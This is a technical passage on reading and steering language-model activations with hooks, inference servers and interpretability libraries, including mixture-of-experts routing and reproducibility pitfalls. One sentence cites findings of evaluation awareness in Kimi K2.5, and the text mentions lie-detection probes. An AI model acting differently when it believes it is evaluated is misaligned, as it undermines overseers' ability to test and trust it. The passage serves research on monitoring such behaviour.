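| Stream after attention | `blocks.20.hook_resid_mid` | Input of `layers[20].post_attention_layernorm` |
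| Normalised copy for the experts | `blocks.20.ln2.hook_normalized` | Output of `layers[20].post_attention_layernorm` |
| Output of the expert block alone | `blocks.20.hook_mlp_out` | Output of `layers[20].mlp` |
| Stream leaving the layer | `blocks.20.hook_resid_post` | Output of `layers[20]` |

All five have the shape [batch, tokens, 2048], so the researcher cannot detect a mix-up by checking shapes. To read a component's input, the researcher uses `register_forward_pre_hook`, which registers a hook that runs before the component.

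Transformers can also return activations without hooks, through the option `output_hidden_states=True`. This gives a list of 49 tensors that starts with the embedding, so `hidden_states[20]` is the stream entering `layers[20]` and `hidden_states[21]` is the stream leaving it. Reading `hidden_states[20]` therefore gives the stream one layer earlier than hooking the output of `layers[20]`. The last entry is an exception because Transformers applies the final normalisation to it.

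Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, tested this indexing on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The output of layer 11 in TransformerLens matched entry 12 in Transformers with a cosine similarity of 0.999998, so the two vectors differed by about 0.2% of their length. Neighbouring layers share most of the same running sum, so a high cosine doesn't prove that the two tools read the same layer. Comparing the TransformerLens output with entries 11 and 13 as well shows whether entry 12 is clearly the best match.

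**Before or after normalisation.** Qwen3's normalisation, RMSNorm, turns the stream h into

x = γ · h / √(mean(h²) + ε)

where γ is a learned scale for each of the 2,048 positions in the vector and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If γ is 1, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0.85, 1.13), and so does (6, 8). A normalised activation therefore contains almost no information about the length of h. A probe that relies on length would work on the stream and fail on the copy that the router reads.

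**Weight preprocessing.** Older versions of TransformerLens changed the weights when they loaded a model, in ways meant to leave the model's predictions the same but make its parts easier to interpret:

- Folding multiplies the scale γ into the next weight matrix and sets γ to 1. The normalised activations change, and the next matrix compensates.
- Centring the writing weights removes the average from everything a component adds to the stream. This is harmless only if the model's normalisation subtracts the average anyway. RMSNorm does not, so this option is unsuitable for Qwen3.
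- Centring the unembedding (the final matrix) subtracts the same number from every logit at a position. The probabilities stay the same, but the logits no longer match those in Transformers.

The default changed in version 3.0. The old loading function, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, applied all three, while the new one, `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers`, keeps the original weights, according to the TransformerLens release notes. Switching a script to the new function without other changes can therefore produce different activations for the same model. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old behaviour. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends that mode for methods that trace a logit back to individual layers, and advises against it when the logits have to match Hugging Face's.

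**Number format.** Jeong had Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B write stories about 20 emotions, and computed a vector for each emotion from the activations. Jeong compared FP16 with the 8-bit format INT8, holding eight other choices fixed. For each format, Jeong measured how similar the emotions were to one another, then compared the two similarity rankings. The rank correlation was 0.527 for Llama and 0.215 for Mistral, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

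These numbers probably overstate the effect of rounding on activations. Each format generated its own stories, and the texts would soon have diverged, so the activations came from different words. When *DECK* compared two formats on identical tokens, the activations stayed nearly the same. Jeong also specified ten stories per template under greedy decoding. Those ten should almost always be identical, which leaves about five distinct stories per emotion instead of 50.

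Converting BF16 activations to FP32 before saving them is exact but doubles the file size. Converting them to FP16 keeps the file size the same, but any value above 65,504 becomes infinity.

**Padding.** Software pads the shorter prompts in a batch so that all have the same length. If the padding is on the right, position −1 of a four-token prompt in a six-token batch is a padding token, and its activation says nothing about the prompt. Jeong therefore read the last token that was not padding. Averages over the router's 12 rows would also include the expert choices for the two padding tokens. The line below keeps only the real ones:

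```python
real = saved["router"][ids["attention_mask"].reshape(-1).bool().cpu()]
```

During generation with a cache, the hook first receives activations for the whole prompt, then for one token at a time, in tensors of shape `[batch, 1, 2048]`. The code above overwrites `saved["resid"]` at every step, so after `model.generate` it would hold only the last step's tensor. A hook for generation should append each tensor to a list instead.

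For a prompt of five tokens and a response of three, the pieces have 5, 1 and 1 rows, or 7 in total. Re-running the full text gives 8 rows because it includes the last token, which the model doesn't process during generation. Corresponding rows can also differ by rounding.

A steering hook that adds a vector to `h[:, -1]` also affects different tokens in each case. During cached generation, it changes the last prompt token and then every generated token that the model processes. In a full re-run, it changes only the final token of the text.

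### Writing down an intervention

Adding a vector to the residual stream takes a few lines:

```python
alpha = 8.0
v = torch.load("v.pt").float()      # 2,048 numbers, total length 1

def steer(module, args, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    new = h + (alpha * v).to(h)
    return (new,) + output[1:] if isinstance(output, tuple) else new
```

The `isinstance` check is there because Qwen and Llama layers have returned a plain tensor instead of a tuple since Transformers 4.54. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) reports that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. For example, an older hook might contain the line `output[0].add_(alpha * v)`, which steers the whole batch when `output` is a tuple. When `output` is a plain tensor, `output[0]` is only the first prompt's activations, so the hook steers only that prompt. This raises no error, and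 the result is correct when the batch has one prompt.

Where a steering vector is added can change its effect. Researchers commonly steer at the input of the feed-forward network, at its output, or at the output of the whole layer. *pre MLP steering*, a blog post on a paper that compared the three, calls the layer output the most expressive. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a vector added to the input of layer 20's expert block can change which experts that block uses, while one added to the layer's output can affect expert choices only from layer 21 on.

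Adding a fixed vector to the expert block's output is equivalent, in exact arithmetic, to adding it to the layer's output, because the layer just adds the block's output to the residual stream. Other interventions have very different effects at the two points. Zeroing the expert block's output removes what the experts contributed, while zeroing the layer's output erases everything the model has computed so far.

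Someone repeating the experiment would need a description such as this one, in addition to the record of the run:

- Hook point: the output of `model.model.layers[20]`, counting from 0, which is `hidden_states[21]`.
- Formula: h′ = h + 8v, with no rescaling afterwards.
- Vector: the file `v.pt` with its checksum, stored in FP32 and scaled to length 1.
- Strength in context: the average length of h at the steered positions before the change.
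- Positions: every prompt token and every generated token that the model processes.
- Timing: active in prefill and decode, with caching on.
- Reference result: the five highest logits for one named prompt with the hook on.

The average norm of h helps others adjust α for another model. The reference result lets another group check its code on one prompt before running thousands.

Rounding in BF16 can also erase parts of a weak intervention, so lowering α does not simply scale the change down. Since v has length 1 and 2,048 elements, a typical element is about 0.022. With α = 8, the hook adds about 0.18 to a typical element of the stream. With α = 1, it adds about 0.022, which has no effect where the stream holds a value between 8 and 16, because neighbouring BF16 numbers there are 0.0625 apart and the sum rounds back to the original value.

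Publishing the vector is safer than publishing only the method for computing it. Jeong varied eight choices in the method for computing emotion vectors, including the number of prompts, the token position, the layer and the use of a chat template. The rank correlation between the resulting sets of vectors fell to 0.02–0.03 in both models, which means the sets were almost unrelated.

### Checking that the hook changes only what it should

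A hook can disturb a run even when its author wants only to read. This one-line hook looks harmless:

```python
lambda module, args, output: saved.setdefault("h", output)
```

Python's `setdefault` stores a value if none exists yet and returns the stored value. On the first prompt, the hook returns the layer's own output and nothing changes. On the second prompt, it returns the first prompt's activations, and PyTorch uses them in place of the correct ones. If the two prompts have the same length, the model runs without an error.

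The remedy is to run the same input with no hook, with a hook that does nothing, and with the real hook, and then to compare the logits:

```python
def run(hook=None):
    handle = layer.register_forward_hook(hook) if hook else None
    try:
        with torch.no_grad():
            return model(**ids, use_cache=False).logits.float().cpu()
    finally:
        if handle:
            handle.remove()

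base, again = run(), run()
nothing = run(lambda module, args, output: None)
real = run(save_resid)
for other in (again, nothing, real):
    print(torch.equal(base, other), (base - other).abs().max().item())
```

The second run without a hook shows whether the setup gives the same results each time. All three lines should print `True` and a difference of 0. If they don't, the table gives the likely cause.

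| Comparison that fails | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| No hook against no hook | The batch shape, the kernels or another setting varies between runs |
| No hook against the do-nothing hook | Attaching any hook makes the software use a different calculation |
| Do-nothing hook against a reading hook | The hook returns a value or edits the activations in place |
| No hook against steering with α = 0 | The steering code changes the format, the length or the shape of h |

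The do-nothing hook is useful because the mere presence of a hook can change the output. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built their own hooks for vLLM and placed them at different points in a layer of Qwen3-0.6B. Hooks on the residual stream, the feed-forward network and the final logits left the output bitwise identical. Hooks on the attention queries and keys changed it in BF16 but not in FP32.

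A hook can change a model's results when a compiler merges several operations into one. Intermediate values can stay in FP32 inside the merged operation, but a hook between two of the original operations forces the software to write the value to memory in the model's own format. In BF16, a value of 1.003 would then become 1.0, and the next operation would start from the rounded number.

Yu and colleagues tested a model without experts, so their list of safe points may not hold for Qwen3-30B-A3B, where rounding can also change the router's choice of experts. The control for a mixture-of-experts model should therefore compare the chosen experts in all 48 layers as well as the logits. It should also run in the same mode as the experiment, because a control on full texts does not test a hook that runs during cached generation, and a control without `torch.compile` does not test a compiled model.

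If the do-nothing hook changes the logits slightly and the researcher can't remove the cause, only larger changes should count as effects of an intervention. For example, if the hook changes logits by up to 0.06, a change of 0.05 during an intervention could come from the hook alone.

A hook that does nothing passes all of these comparisons, but it can be caught by making a large change on purpose and checking that the output moves. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of how language models handle physics questions, did this before its experiments. It replaced activations in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded logit changes of 30.55 and 25.72, far more than rounding could produce. Both models also passed tests of extraction and determinism. A third model, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, passed only the tests of determinism and log-probabilities,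 and its validation prompt never triggered the reasoning markers that the study had assumed.

Gradient checkpointing saves memory by discarding activations in the forward pass and recomputing them in the backward pass, so hooks run twice, as *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) points out. A hook that adds each activation to a running average would count each one twice. Researchers who compute gradients can detect this by printing how many times the hook runs.

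### TransformerLens, nnsight and interp-engine

Hand-written hooks are short, but model families name their components differently. GPT-2 keeps its layers in `model.transformer.h`, while Llama and Qwen keep theirs in `model.model.layers`. Interpretability libraries vary in how they hide these differences, which affects how closely their numbers match the original model's.

TransformerLens originally reimplemented each model so that all models had the same hook names. A model couldn't be used until someone had rewritten it, and the rewrite could differ slightly from the original. Version 3 instead wraps Hugging Face's code. Its developers say it supports more than 9,000 models and that its logits and activations match Hugging Face's by default. The old rewritten models are still available, though the developers discourage their use, so a paper that cites only "TransformerLens" doesn't identify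 which code ran.

nnsight has always run the Hugging Face code. It lets researchers write their reads and changes inside a block of Python, and applies them while the model runs. It keeps the original component names, so scripts written for one model family may fail on another, and a change in Transformers can break them. Dumas wrote nnterp to address both problems. It sits on top of nnsight, gives layers the same names in every supported model, and returns the same kind of output whether the layer produces a tuple or a tensor.

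When nnterp loads a model, it checks that outputs have the right shapes, that interventions change the result, and that layer skipping works. These checks caught the Transformers 4.54 change on the day of its release. nnterp supports Qwen3's mixture-of-experts version, but at publication Dumas listed access to routing logits as future work, so a study of routing would still need a hook like the one above.

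Hooks and nnsight slow a model down, largely because copying activations to main memory makes the GPU wait. Yu and colleagues measured this on an H100 with seven hooks per layer in three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. On average, PyTorch hooks increased running time by 47% and nnsight by 62%. Their own tool, DMI-Lib, increased it by 3.6% because it copies data in the background. They had an interest in showing the alternatives at their worst. A study that reads two points in one layer would lose much less time.

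Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, released interp-engine on August 31, 2026. It runs on vLLM and offers 34 standard hook points, whose names are the same for models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. Its developer reports more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large mixture-of-experts model (Lin, 2026, *Introducing: interp-engine*). In a demonstration on that model, interp-engine finished about seven times as fast as Transformers and gave the same outputs. Capturing activations inside an inference server adds complications that a Transformers script avoids.

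| Tool | Code that runs the model | Check before comparing activations |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | Hugging Face's | Tuple or tensor output, and which side of the layer |
| TransformerLens 3 | Hugging Face's, wrapped | Whether compatibility mode is on |
| TransformerLens, older loading function | A rewritten copy | Folding and centring of weights |
| nnsight, with or without nnterp | Hugging Face's, wrapped | The Transformers version |
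| interp-engine | vLLM's, extended | Attention kernels, batch settings and the vLLM version |

Lin's team compared the outputs of more than 50 models with those of other interpretability tools and of Transformers, and plans to repeat the comparisons. It found incorrect outputs in other tools that researchers were already using, and helped to fix them. The announcement doesn't identify the tools, describe the errors, or give the size of any disagreement, so readers can't tell from it whether an earlier study relied on a faulty hook point. Lin's team published the comparison scripts with the code, so researchers can run them on the exact model and version that a study used.

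In TransformerLens' tests of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, in half precision, the errors in the logits relative to the original model had a standard deviation of about 0.002. According to TransformerLens' *Special Cases*, errors in such models vary more than usual because a small discrepancy can select a different expert. It recommends skipping weight preprocessing. A standard deviation can hide a few tokens with much larger errors, so a comparison of two tools should also report the largest difference and the number of tokens whose experts changed.

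When two tools disagree, finding the first point where their activations differ helps narrow down the cause. The researcher runs both on the same token IDs and unprocessed weights, then compares the residual stream after the embedding and after each layer. In TransformerLens, `enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)` provides the old hook names without changing the weights. If the difference jumps suddenly at one layer, that suggests a wrong hook point, a faulty component or, in a model with a router, the router choosing a different expert. A difference that grows slowly suggests rounding.

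Repeating the comparison in FP32 can show whether a difference comes from a bug or from rounding. FP32 keeps 16 more binary digits than BF16, so rounding differences should shrink by a factor of tens of thousands, while a difference caused by a bug stays about the same size. Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up about 122 gigabytes in FP32 and does not fit on one H100, but the test needs only a few short prompts, so the model can run slowly from main memory.

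## Collecting activations from Kimi K2 inside an inference server

Hooks in Transformers are fast enough for a few thousand prompts, but not for billions of tokens from the largest open-weight models. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the interpretability company Goodfire collected one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of Moonshot's mixture-of-experts model, which has about a trillion parameters. Goodfire used the activations to train a sparse autoencoder. Tens of millions of tokens are enough to train one for a small model, but larger models represent more concepts and need more data.

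Processing 3 billion tokens at 100 tokens per second would take 347 days. With a modified version of SGLang, Goodfire processed 14,000 tokens per second on a server with eight GPUs, so ten such servers could process all 3 billion tokens in about six hours. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes, or 11,000 bytes per token. A Kimi K2 vector has 7,168 numbers and takes up 14,336 bytes in a 16-bit format, so compression saved about a quarter of the space. Goodfire doesn't specify whether the compression was lossless, which matters for comparing the stored values bit for bit.

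The texts already existed, so the server only had to prefill them. This is the usual two-step workflow, except that an inference engine also runs the second pass.

### What a hook receives in a server

In Transformers, the first index of a hooked layer's activations identifies the prompt. SGLang and vLLM merge all active requests, so the hook receives one tensor of shape [total tokens, vector length]. Three prompts of 5, 3 and 4 tokens arrive as 12 rows, and nothing in the tensor marks where each prompt ends.

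The demonstration code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) takes the last row of this tensor to get the activation at a prompt's final token. This is correct when each pass contains one prompt, but with three prompts it would return the activation for only the third. The hook also writes every result to the same file, so each pass would overwrite the previous pass's result.

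Because engines process long prompts in chunks, the hook also receives one document in pieces, mixed with pieces of others.

Kimi K2 runs on eight GPUs under tensor parallelism, so at some points inside a layer each GPU has only part of the result. After the GPUs add their parts together, all eight hold the same complete vector, and saving it from every GPU would take 264 terabytes instead of 33.

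vLLM also stores the residual stream differently from Transformers. According to *VERS* (2026), a study that steers reasoning models, vLLM keeps the newest output and the rest of the stream in separate tensors, so a hook has to add them to get the full stream. The demonstration code above saves only the first item when a layer returns a pair. If the pair consists of these two tensors, the code saves the feed-forward network's output and leaves out everything that earlier components contributed. The shape is the same either way.

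### Why execution graphs skip hooks

A GPU normally waits for Python to launch each kernel. To save that time, engines record the sequence of launches once as a CUDA graph and replay it with a single command. This helps most in decode, where each step does little work and launching kernels takes up a larger share of the time.

A hook is Python code, and replaying a graph runs no Python. NVIDIA's *Numerical Errors* shows this with a small model that has three layers inside a container. The container and all three layers had hooks, but only the container's hook ran, and no error was raised.

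Steering can fail in a subtler way when a graph stores a changeable value as a constant. In another of NVIDIA's examples, a graph recorded during a calculation of 2³ still returned 8 when the program later needed to compute 2⁴ and 2⁵, because the recording had fixed the exponent at 3. Similarly, if an engine records a graph while a steering hook is active with α = 8 as an ordinary Python number, changing α to 12 afterwards would have no effect. Keeping α in a fixed place in GPU memory and overwriting it there solves this.

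A graph also reuses its output memory on every replay, so if a researcher keeps a reference to an output instead of copying it, the next replay will overwrite the values.

According to vLLM's *CUDA Graphs*, vLLM by default uses a full graph for decode and smaller graphs for prefill, with attention running as ordinary code between the smaller graphs. If no recorded graph fits a batch, vLLM runs that batch without one. A hook that works in one test may therefore not run on every batch. The simplest solution is to turn graphs off, which makes the server slower, by setting `cudagraph_mode` to `NONE` or by loading the model with `enforce_eager=True`, as in the demonstration code above.

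Goodfire did not use CUDA graphs because it needed only prefill, where they matter less. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) describes breakable graphs, which SGLang extended to prefill in April 2026 and now uses there by default. These graphs are recorded in segments, and SGLang runs ordinary code in the breaks between them. Anyone who adapts Goodfire's method to a current version of SGLang has to turn prefill graphs off or put the capture code in one of these breaks.

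### Copying activations without stopping the model

Goodfire captured the residual stream after the layer had added the expert block's output, the point named `hook_resid_post` in TransformerLens. By then the eight GPUs have combined their results, so the capture code doesn't have to reassemble a vector from slices.

The amount of data leaving the GPUs was modest. At 14,000 tokens per second, one layer of Kimi K2 produces about 200 megabytes per second, far less than the connection to main memory can carry. The difficulty is that an ordinary copy makes the model wait until the copy is complete. Goodfire avoided the wait with a pipeline that runs alongside the model:

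1. The forward pass copies the activations into a reserved buffer on the same GPU, which is fast because the data never leave GPU memory.
2. It adds a short record to a queue in main memory. The record contains the location of the copy, the details needed to identify its tokens, and a signal that shows when the copy is complete.
3. A separate thread waits for the signal, then moves the activations to main memory.
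4. Another thread splits the batch into its original texts, labels the vectors, compresses them and writes them to disk.

The first copy also protects the data, because the engine reuses its working memory and a thread that read the original tensor later could find another batch's values there. Without the completion signal, the thread could read a partly filled buffer.

Goodfire later used the same modified server for steering. It trained a sparse autoencoder on the 3 billion vectors and used the autoencoder's features to change Kimi K2 Thinking's reasoning during generation.

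### Matching each vector to its token

The label on a stored vector is its provenance: the text it came from and its position in that text. Goodfire recorded a sequence ID, a token offset and a chunk index for each piece. Within one pass, the position of a token is

position = (row − first row of this request) + tokens of this request processed earlier

Suppose a server processes at most six tokens per pass and receives two prompts, "Paris is in France" and "Marie Curie won two prizes", with one token per word. The first pass contains the whole first prompt and "Marie Curie". The second pass contains "won two prizes" in rows 0 to 2. The first pass processed two tokens of that prompt, so the position of "prizes" in it is (2 − 0) + 2 = 4.

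If the software loses the offset of 2, it labels the second pass like this:

| Row in second pass | Token that produced the vector | Label without the offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | won (position 2) | Marie (position 0) |
| 1 | two (position 3) | Curie (position 1) |
| 2 | prizes (position 4) | won (position 2) |

The program doesn't crash, the file contains the expected five vectors for a five-token prompt, and every label is a real token from the right text. Checking that each position occurs exactly once would reveal the error, because positions 0 and 1 occur twice and positions 3 and 4 are missing.

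Training a sparse autoencoder would not reveal the mistake either, because the autoencoder learns from the vectors alone and would reconstruct them just as well. But researchers interpret a feature by looking at the tokens on which it is most active, so a feature that responds to "prizes" would seem to respond to "won". Only tokens after the first chunk would have wrong labels, so the mistake would affect long documents but not short test prompts.

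Prefix caching can cause the same error. If 80 tokens of a 128-token prompt are already cached, the hook receives only 48 rows, and the first row is for position 80. Turning the prefix cache off is the simplest way to get a row for every token.

Some of SGLang's internal fields change meaning between prefill and decode. Goodfire gives `seq_lens` as an example. Code that reads it correctly in one phase can therefore assign the wrong boundaries in the other.

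Models such as Qwen3 and Kimi K2 add nothing to the token embeddings before the first layer, so the vector entering that layer at each position is a row of the embedding table. A researcher can test the token labels by running the same capture code there on a sample of texts and checking that each vector equals the table's row for its labeled token. The match should be exact, because the model has only looked the numbers up and hasn't done any arithmetic that could round them. The test can't tell two occurrences of the same token apart, so the sample should include long and varied texts.

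### vLLM-Lens

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute released *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in for reading and steering activations in vLLM, partly because some behaviours appear only in large models. The announcement cites work by Read and colleagues that found signs of evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5 but not in smaller models.

The researcher lists the layers to read in each request's sampling settings. vLLM records the row where each request starts in `query_start_loc` and the request IDs, in the same order, in `req_ids`. With prompts of 5, 3 and 4 tokens, the boundaries are 0, 5, 8 and 12, so the second request occupies rows 5 to 7. The plug-in reads or steers only the rows of the requests concerned, so one batch can contain steered, probed and ordinary requests.

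When several GPUs share a layer, the plug-in steers on all of them because each needs the altered stream. It captures activations from only one, since the others hold the same vectors. It then compresses the activations losslessly. It also removes surplus activations, because vLLM's scheduler often runs a little ahead of the tokens it needs, and a response could otherwise contain more activation rows than tokens.

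The speed test used OPT-30B, an older model that is not a mixture of experts, to generate 1,000 responses to prompts from the Alpaca dataset on a single GPU. Each tool saved the residual stream at one layer for every token. *vLLM-Lens* was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as the vLLM version of nnsight and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without saving activations.

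These figures favour the plug-in somewhat. Its developers ran the test on the computer cluster they had optimised it for and left the other libraries on their default settings. They also tested an upcoming version of nnsight, which was as fast as *vLLM-Lens* on one GPU and 1.9 times slower on four. The advantage over nnsight therefore came mostly from a fault that nnsight's developers were already fixing, while Transformers was slower because of its engine.

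In a second test, the team ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples. The evaluation took 1 minute 56 seconds for gpt-oss-120b on one node with four H100s, and 4 minutes 26 seconds for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on four such nodes (16 GPUs).

The plug-in's main limitation is that it covers only the residual stream. Reading routing logits would require adding a hook to the plug-in's source code, which its developers consider easy enough for a coding agent.

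### Built-in extraction, vLLM Hook and DMI

vLLM has included its own way of saving activations since version 0.18.0. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that it was built for speculative decoding, where small draft models learn from the large model's activations. One reason for adding it was that activations from Transformers can differ slightly from vLLM's and cause bugs in training.

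vLLM can already pass activations to a draft model, so the developers wrote a draft model that makes no predictions and stores the activations it receives in its own key-value cache. An existing vLLM component for moving cached data then writes the activations to disk. Because vLLM manages this cache like any other, it reserves memory for the activations and keeps them matched to their tokens.

Each output file contains the activations and the list of token IDs, so a researcher can check which token belongs to each row. The first version saved only prompt tokens. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, setting `include_output_tokens` now also saves generated tokens. Chunked prefill must be off, although the original design was meant to support it.

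To save the last layer's output, the researcher passes the total number of layers as the layer number, which would be 48 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The numbering therefore seems to follow Transformers' `hidden_states`, except that vLLM saves the last entry before the final normalisation.

IBM's plug-in can save activations, as well as the queries and keys needed to recompute attention patterns. Yu and colleagues tested its first version, v0, and found that the first token took 10 to 15 times as long to arrive as in plain vLLM, even at one request per second. Each hook stopped the model to copy data and prevented vLLM from using graphs. The current release, *vLLM Hook v1*, builds capture and steering into the graphs by default, so the v0 result no longer applies.

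Yu and colleagues' DMI-Lib (DMI) captures the widest range of data. Its hook is a GPU operation rather than Python code, so a CUDA graph can record it along with the rest of the model. In a test on Qwen3-1.7B in Transformers, DMI slowed a decode step by 5%, compared with 64% when ordinary Python hooks replaced the GPU operation.

ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* compares DMI with vLLM's built-in extraction on Qwen3-4B. The built-in feature saved 37 tensors per request, all from the residual stream. DMI's hooks ran about 438 times per forward pass and also captured queries, keys, values, feed-forward inputs and outputs, and logits. With 32 prompts in a batch, DMI reduced prefill speed by 2.7% and the built-in feature reduced it by 41.7%, according to ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*. With one prompt, the reductions were 14.0% for DMI and 20.4% for the built-in feature.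 The developers took these measurements themselves and did not include disk-write time.

| Tool | Engine | What it captures | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's modified server | SGLang | Residual stream after a layer, in prefill | Yes, added later |
| vLLM-Lens | vLLM | Residual stream | Yes |
| Built-in extraction | vLLM 0.18.0 and later | Residual stream at chosen layers | No |
| vLLM Hook v1 | vLLM | Residual stream, queries and keys | Yes |
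| DMI | vLLM, Transformers | Most intermediate values, except attention patterns in fast kernels | Planned |

By default, DMI slows the model down and saves everything if the GPU produces activations faster than the connection can carry them. An optional "best-effort" setting instead drops some requests' activations. Which ones it drops can depend on the server's load, so two runs on the same prompts could save different data. An interpretability study should keep the default.

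### Whether the captured values repeat

Most of these tests measure speed, and there is less evidence that the tools label vectors correctly. *VERS* used audits to confirm that its steering vectors reached the intended tokens. IBM's *vLLM.hook* describes its all-token capture as "numerically equivalent" to vLLM's built-in extraction. Agreement between two tools with different code makes a labelling error less likely, though both run inside vLLM and could share a fault. Goodfire's successful steering is indirect evidence, because researchers need roughly correct labels to find useful features, but a few mislabelled tokens in a thousand would be hard to notice.

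None of the reports compares activations from two captures of the same tokens bit by bit. The earlier test by Yu and colleagues comes closest. It shows whether capturing changes the model's output, but not whether a second capture in a different batch would return the same activations.

With ordinary kernels, a second harvest often would not reproduce the same activations. Goodfire's server merged requests as they arrived, so it would probably group the texts differently the second time, which would change the rounding. In Kimi K2, rounding could also change which experts process a token and move its vector much further. This is unlikely to matter much for training a sparse autoencoder on 3 billion vectors, since a few changed vectors have little weight. It matters for a claim about one token, such as whether a feature was active when the model made a particular decision.

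Batch-invariant kernels should make the captured values repeatable, provided that the capture code doesn't change which kernels run. To check this, a researcher could capture 200 texts one at a time, again in mixed batches, and again after restarting the server. The comparison should match vectors by text and position, not by their order in the file, and should include some texts long enough for the engine to split into chunks. If shifting the rows by a fixed number removes large differences, the labels are wrong. If the differences are small and scattered, the cause is rounding. A few large differences that no shift removes would suggest, in a model like Kimi K2, that some tokens went to different experts.

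## GPT-4 in 2023 and the limit on tokens per expert

Rounding can let other people's requests change which experts process a token. Some mixture-of-experts systems also allow this by design, because they limit how many tokens each expert may process. In 2023 this limit became a popular explanation for why GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave varying answers at temperature zero.

In August 2023, the blogger 152334H published a post titled *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE*. 152334H sent one prompt repeatedly at temperature zero to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and several older OpenAI models, and GPT-4 gave the most distinct completions. 152334H attributed this to GPT-4 being a mixture-of-experts model in which tokens from different users competed for places in the experts.

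OpenAI had not published GPT-4's architecture, so the first half of the argument relied on leaks and rumours. The comparison was also weak evidence for the second half, because the models differed in many ways besides whether they had experts. The number of distinct texts depends on how often the top two tokens nearly tie and how much the server's load varies, and an outside user could not measure either.

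The idea spread anyway. In *Why the API output is inconsistent even after the temperature is set*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user listed it and rounding as the two most convincing theories. The user described tokens in a "race condition" with those of other requests, which suggests thread timing. But the mechanism doesn't depend on timing, since the same batch always gives the same result.

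### Why a system would limit its experts

A router can send many tokens to one expert and few to another, but hardware that multiplies matrices in batches needs every expert's input to be the same size. *MegaBlocks* (2022), a study of faster training for mixture-of-experts models, explains that earlier systems gave each expert a fixed number of places for tokens. They filled empty places with padding and dropped any tokens that didn't fit. Google's TPU chips also required every input size to be set before the program ran.

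The number of places is the expert capacity. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, gave the formula for models that use one expert per token. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) included the number of experts per token, K:

capacity = (tokens in the batch × K ÷ number of experts) × capacity factor

The part in brackets is each expert's share if the router spreads tokens evenly. A capacity factor of 1 leaves no slack above that share, and a factor of 1.25 gives each expert room for a quarter more tokens.

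A dropped token stays in the text but skips the expert layer, so that transformer block adds only the attention output to the token's residual stream. If K is more than 1, one expert can drop a token while another still processes it. In *GShard* (2020), an early Google system with up to two experts per token, the layer's output was zero only when both experts were full.

Fedus and colleagues typically saw fewer than 1% of tokens dropped, helped by a training penalty for routing tokens unevenly. But if each of 48 layers independently dropped 1% of tokens, 38% of tokens would miss at least one expert layer.

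### Eight tokens and four experts

Suppose a layer has four experts, sends each token to one expert, and has a capacity factor of 1. A batch contains eight tokens, so each expert can process 8 ÷ 4 × 1 = 2 tokens. Four of the tokens are "Paris is in France", and the router sends them to experts 1, 1, 2 and 3. The other four belong to another user's request, which comes first in the batch.

If the other request is B, whose tokens go to experts 2, 3, 4 and 4, all the tokens fit. If it is C, whose tokens go to experts 1, 2, 2 and 4, two of the four words do not fit.

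| Expert | Batch with request B | Batch with request C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris, is | C1, Paris (no place for "is") |
| 2 | B1, in | C2, C3 (no place for "in") |
| 3 | B2, France | France |
| 4 | B3, B4 | C4 |

The router gave "is" and "in" the same scores in both batches, and no rounding was involved. The activations still differ, and attention carries the difference to other tokens in later layers.

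Running the request alone doesn't solve the problem, because each expert's capacity shrinks with the batch. With four tokens and four experts, each expert has room for only one token, so "Paris" displaces "is", while "in" keeps its expert. The same four words have now been processed in three different ways.

A capacity factor of 1.5 would give each expert three places and prevent all drops in the batches with B and C, but four of the twelve places would be empty. To prevent drops in every possible batch, the factor has to equal the number of experts divided by K, which is 4 in the example and would be 16 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

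Some systems move a surplus token to another expert with free places instead of dropping it. Systems also differ in which tokens they drop or move. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) describes the usual order, in which the system assigns the first choice of every token in the batch, then every second choice. Being first in the batch therefore protects a token's first choice but not its second, because the second expert may already be full of tokens from later requests that chose it first. Other systems keep the tokens with the highest routing probabilities, so a token's place in the batch gives it no protection.

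### Deterministic for a batch

The 2023 argument drew on a paper from the same month, *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, in which Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) proposed an image model where every expert processes weighted averages of all the tokens, so no token competes for a place. They also pointed out that a limit on tokens per expert can leave a model deterministic for a whole batch but not for a single text, so the same text can give different results in different batches.

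The statement holds only if the system enforces a capacity limit and the tokens sharing that limit come from different texts. *GShard* divided a training batch into groups and gave each group its own share of every expert's places. If each group contained a single text, other people's requests could not take that text's places. The claim about GPT-4 depended on both conditions holding on OpenAI's servers, which nobody outside the company could check.

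A limit would also undermine the usual two-step workflow. A token competes with tokens from other requests during decode, but mainly with tokens of the same text in a second pass over the finished text. It could therefore be processed by its expert in one pass but not the other, even in exact arithmetic. If the system keeps the tokens with the highest probabilities, a later token can displace an earlier one, so activations can depend on later tokens.

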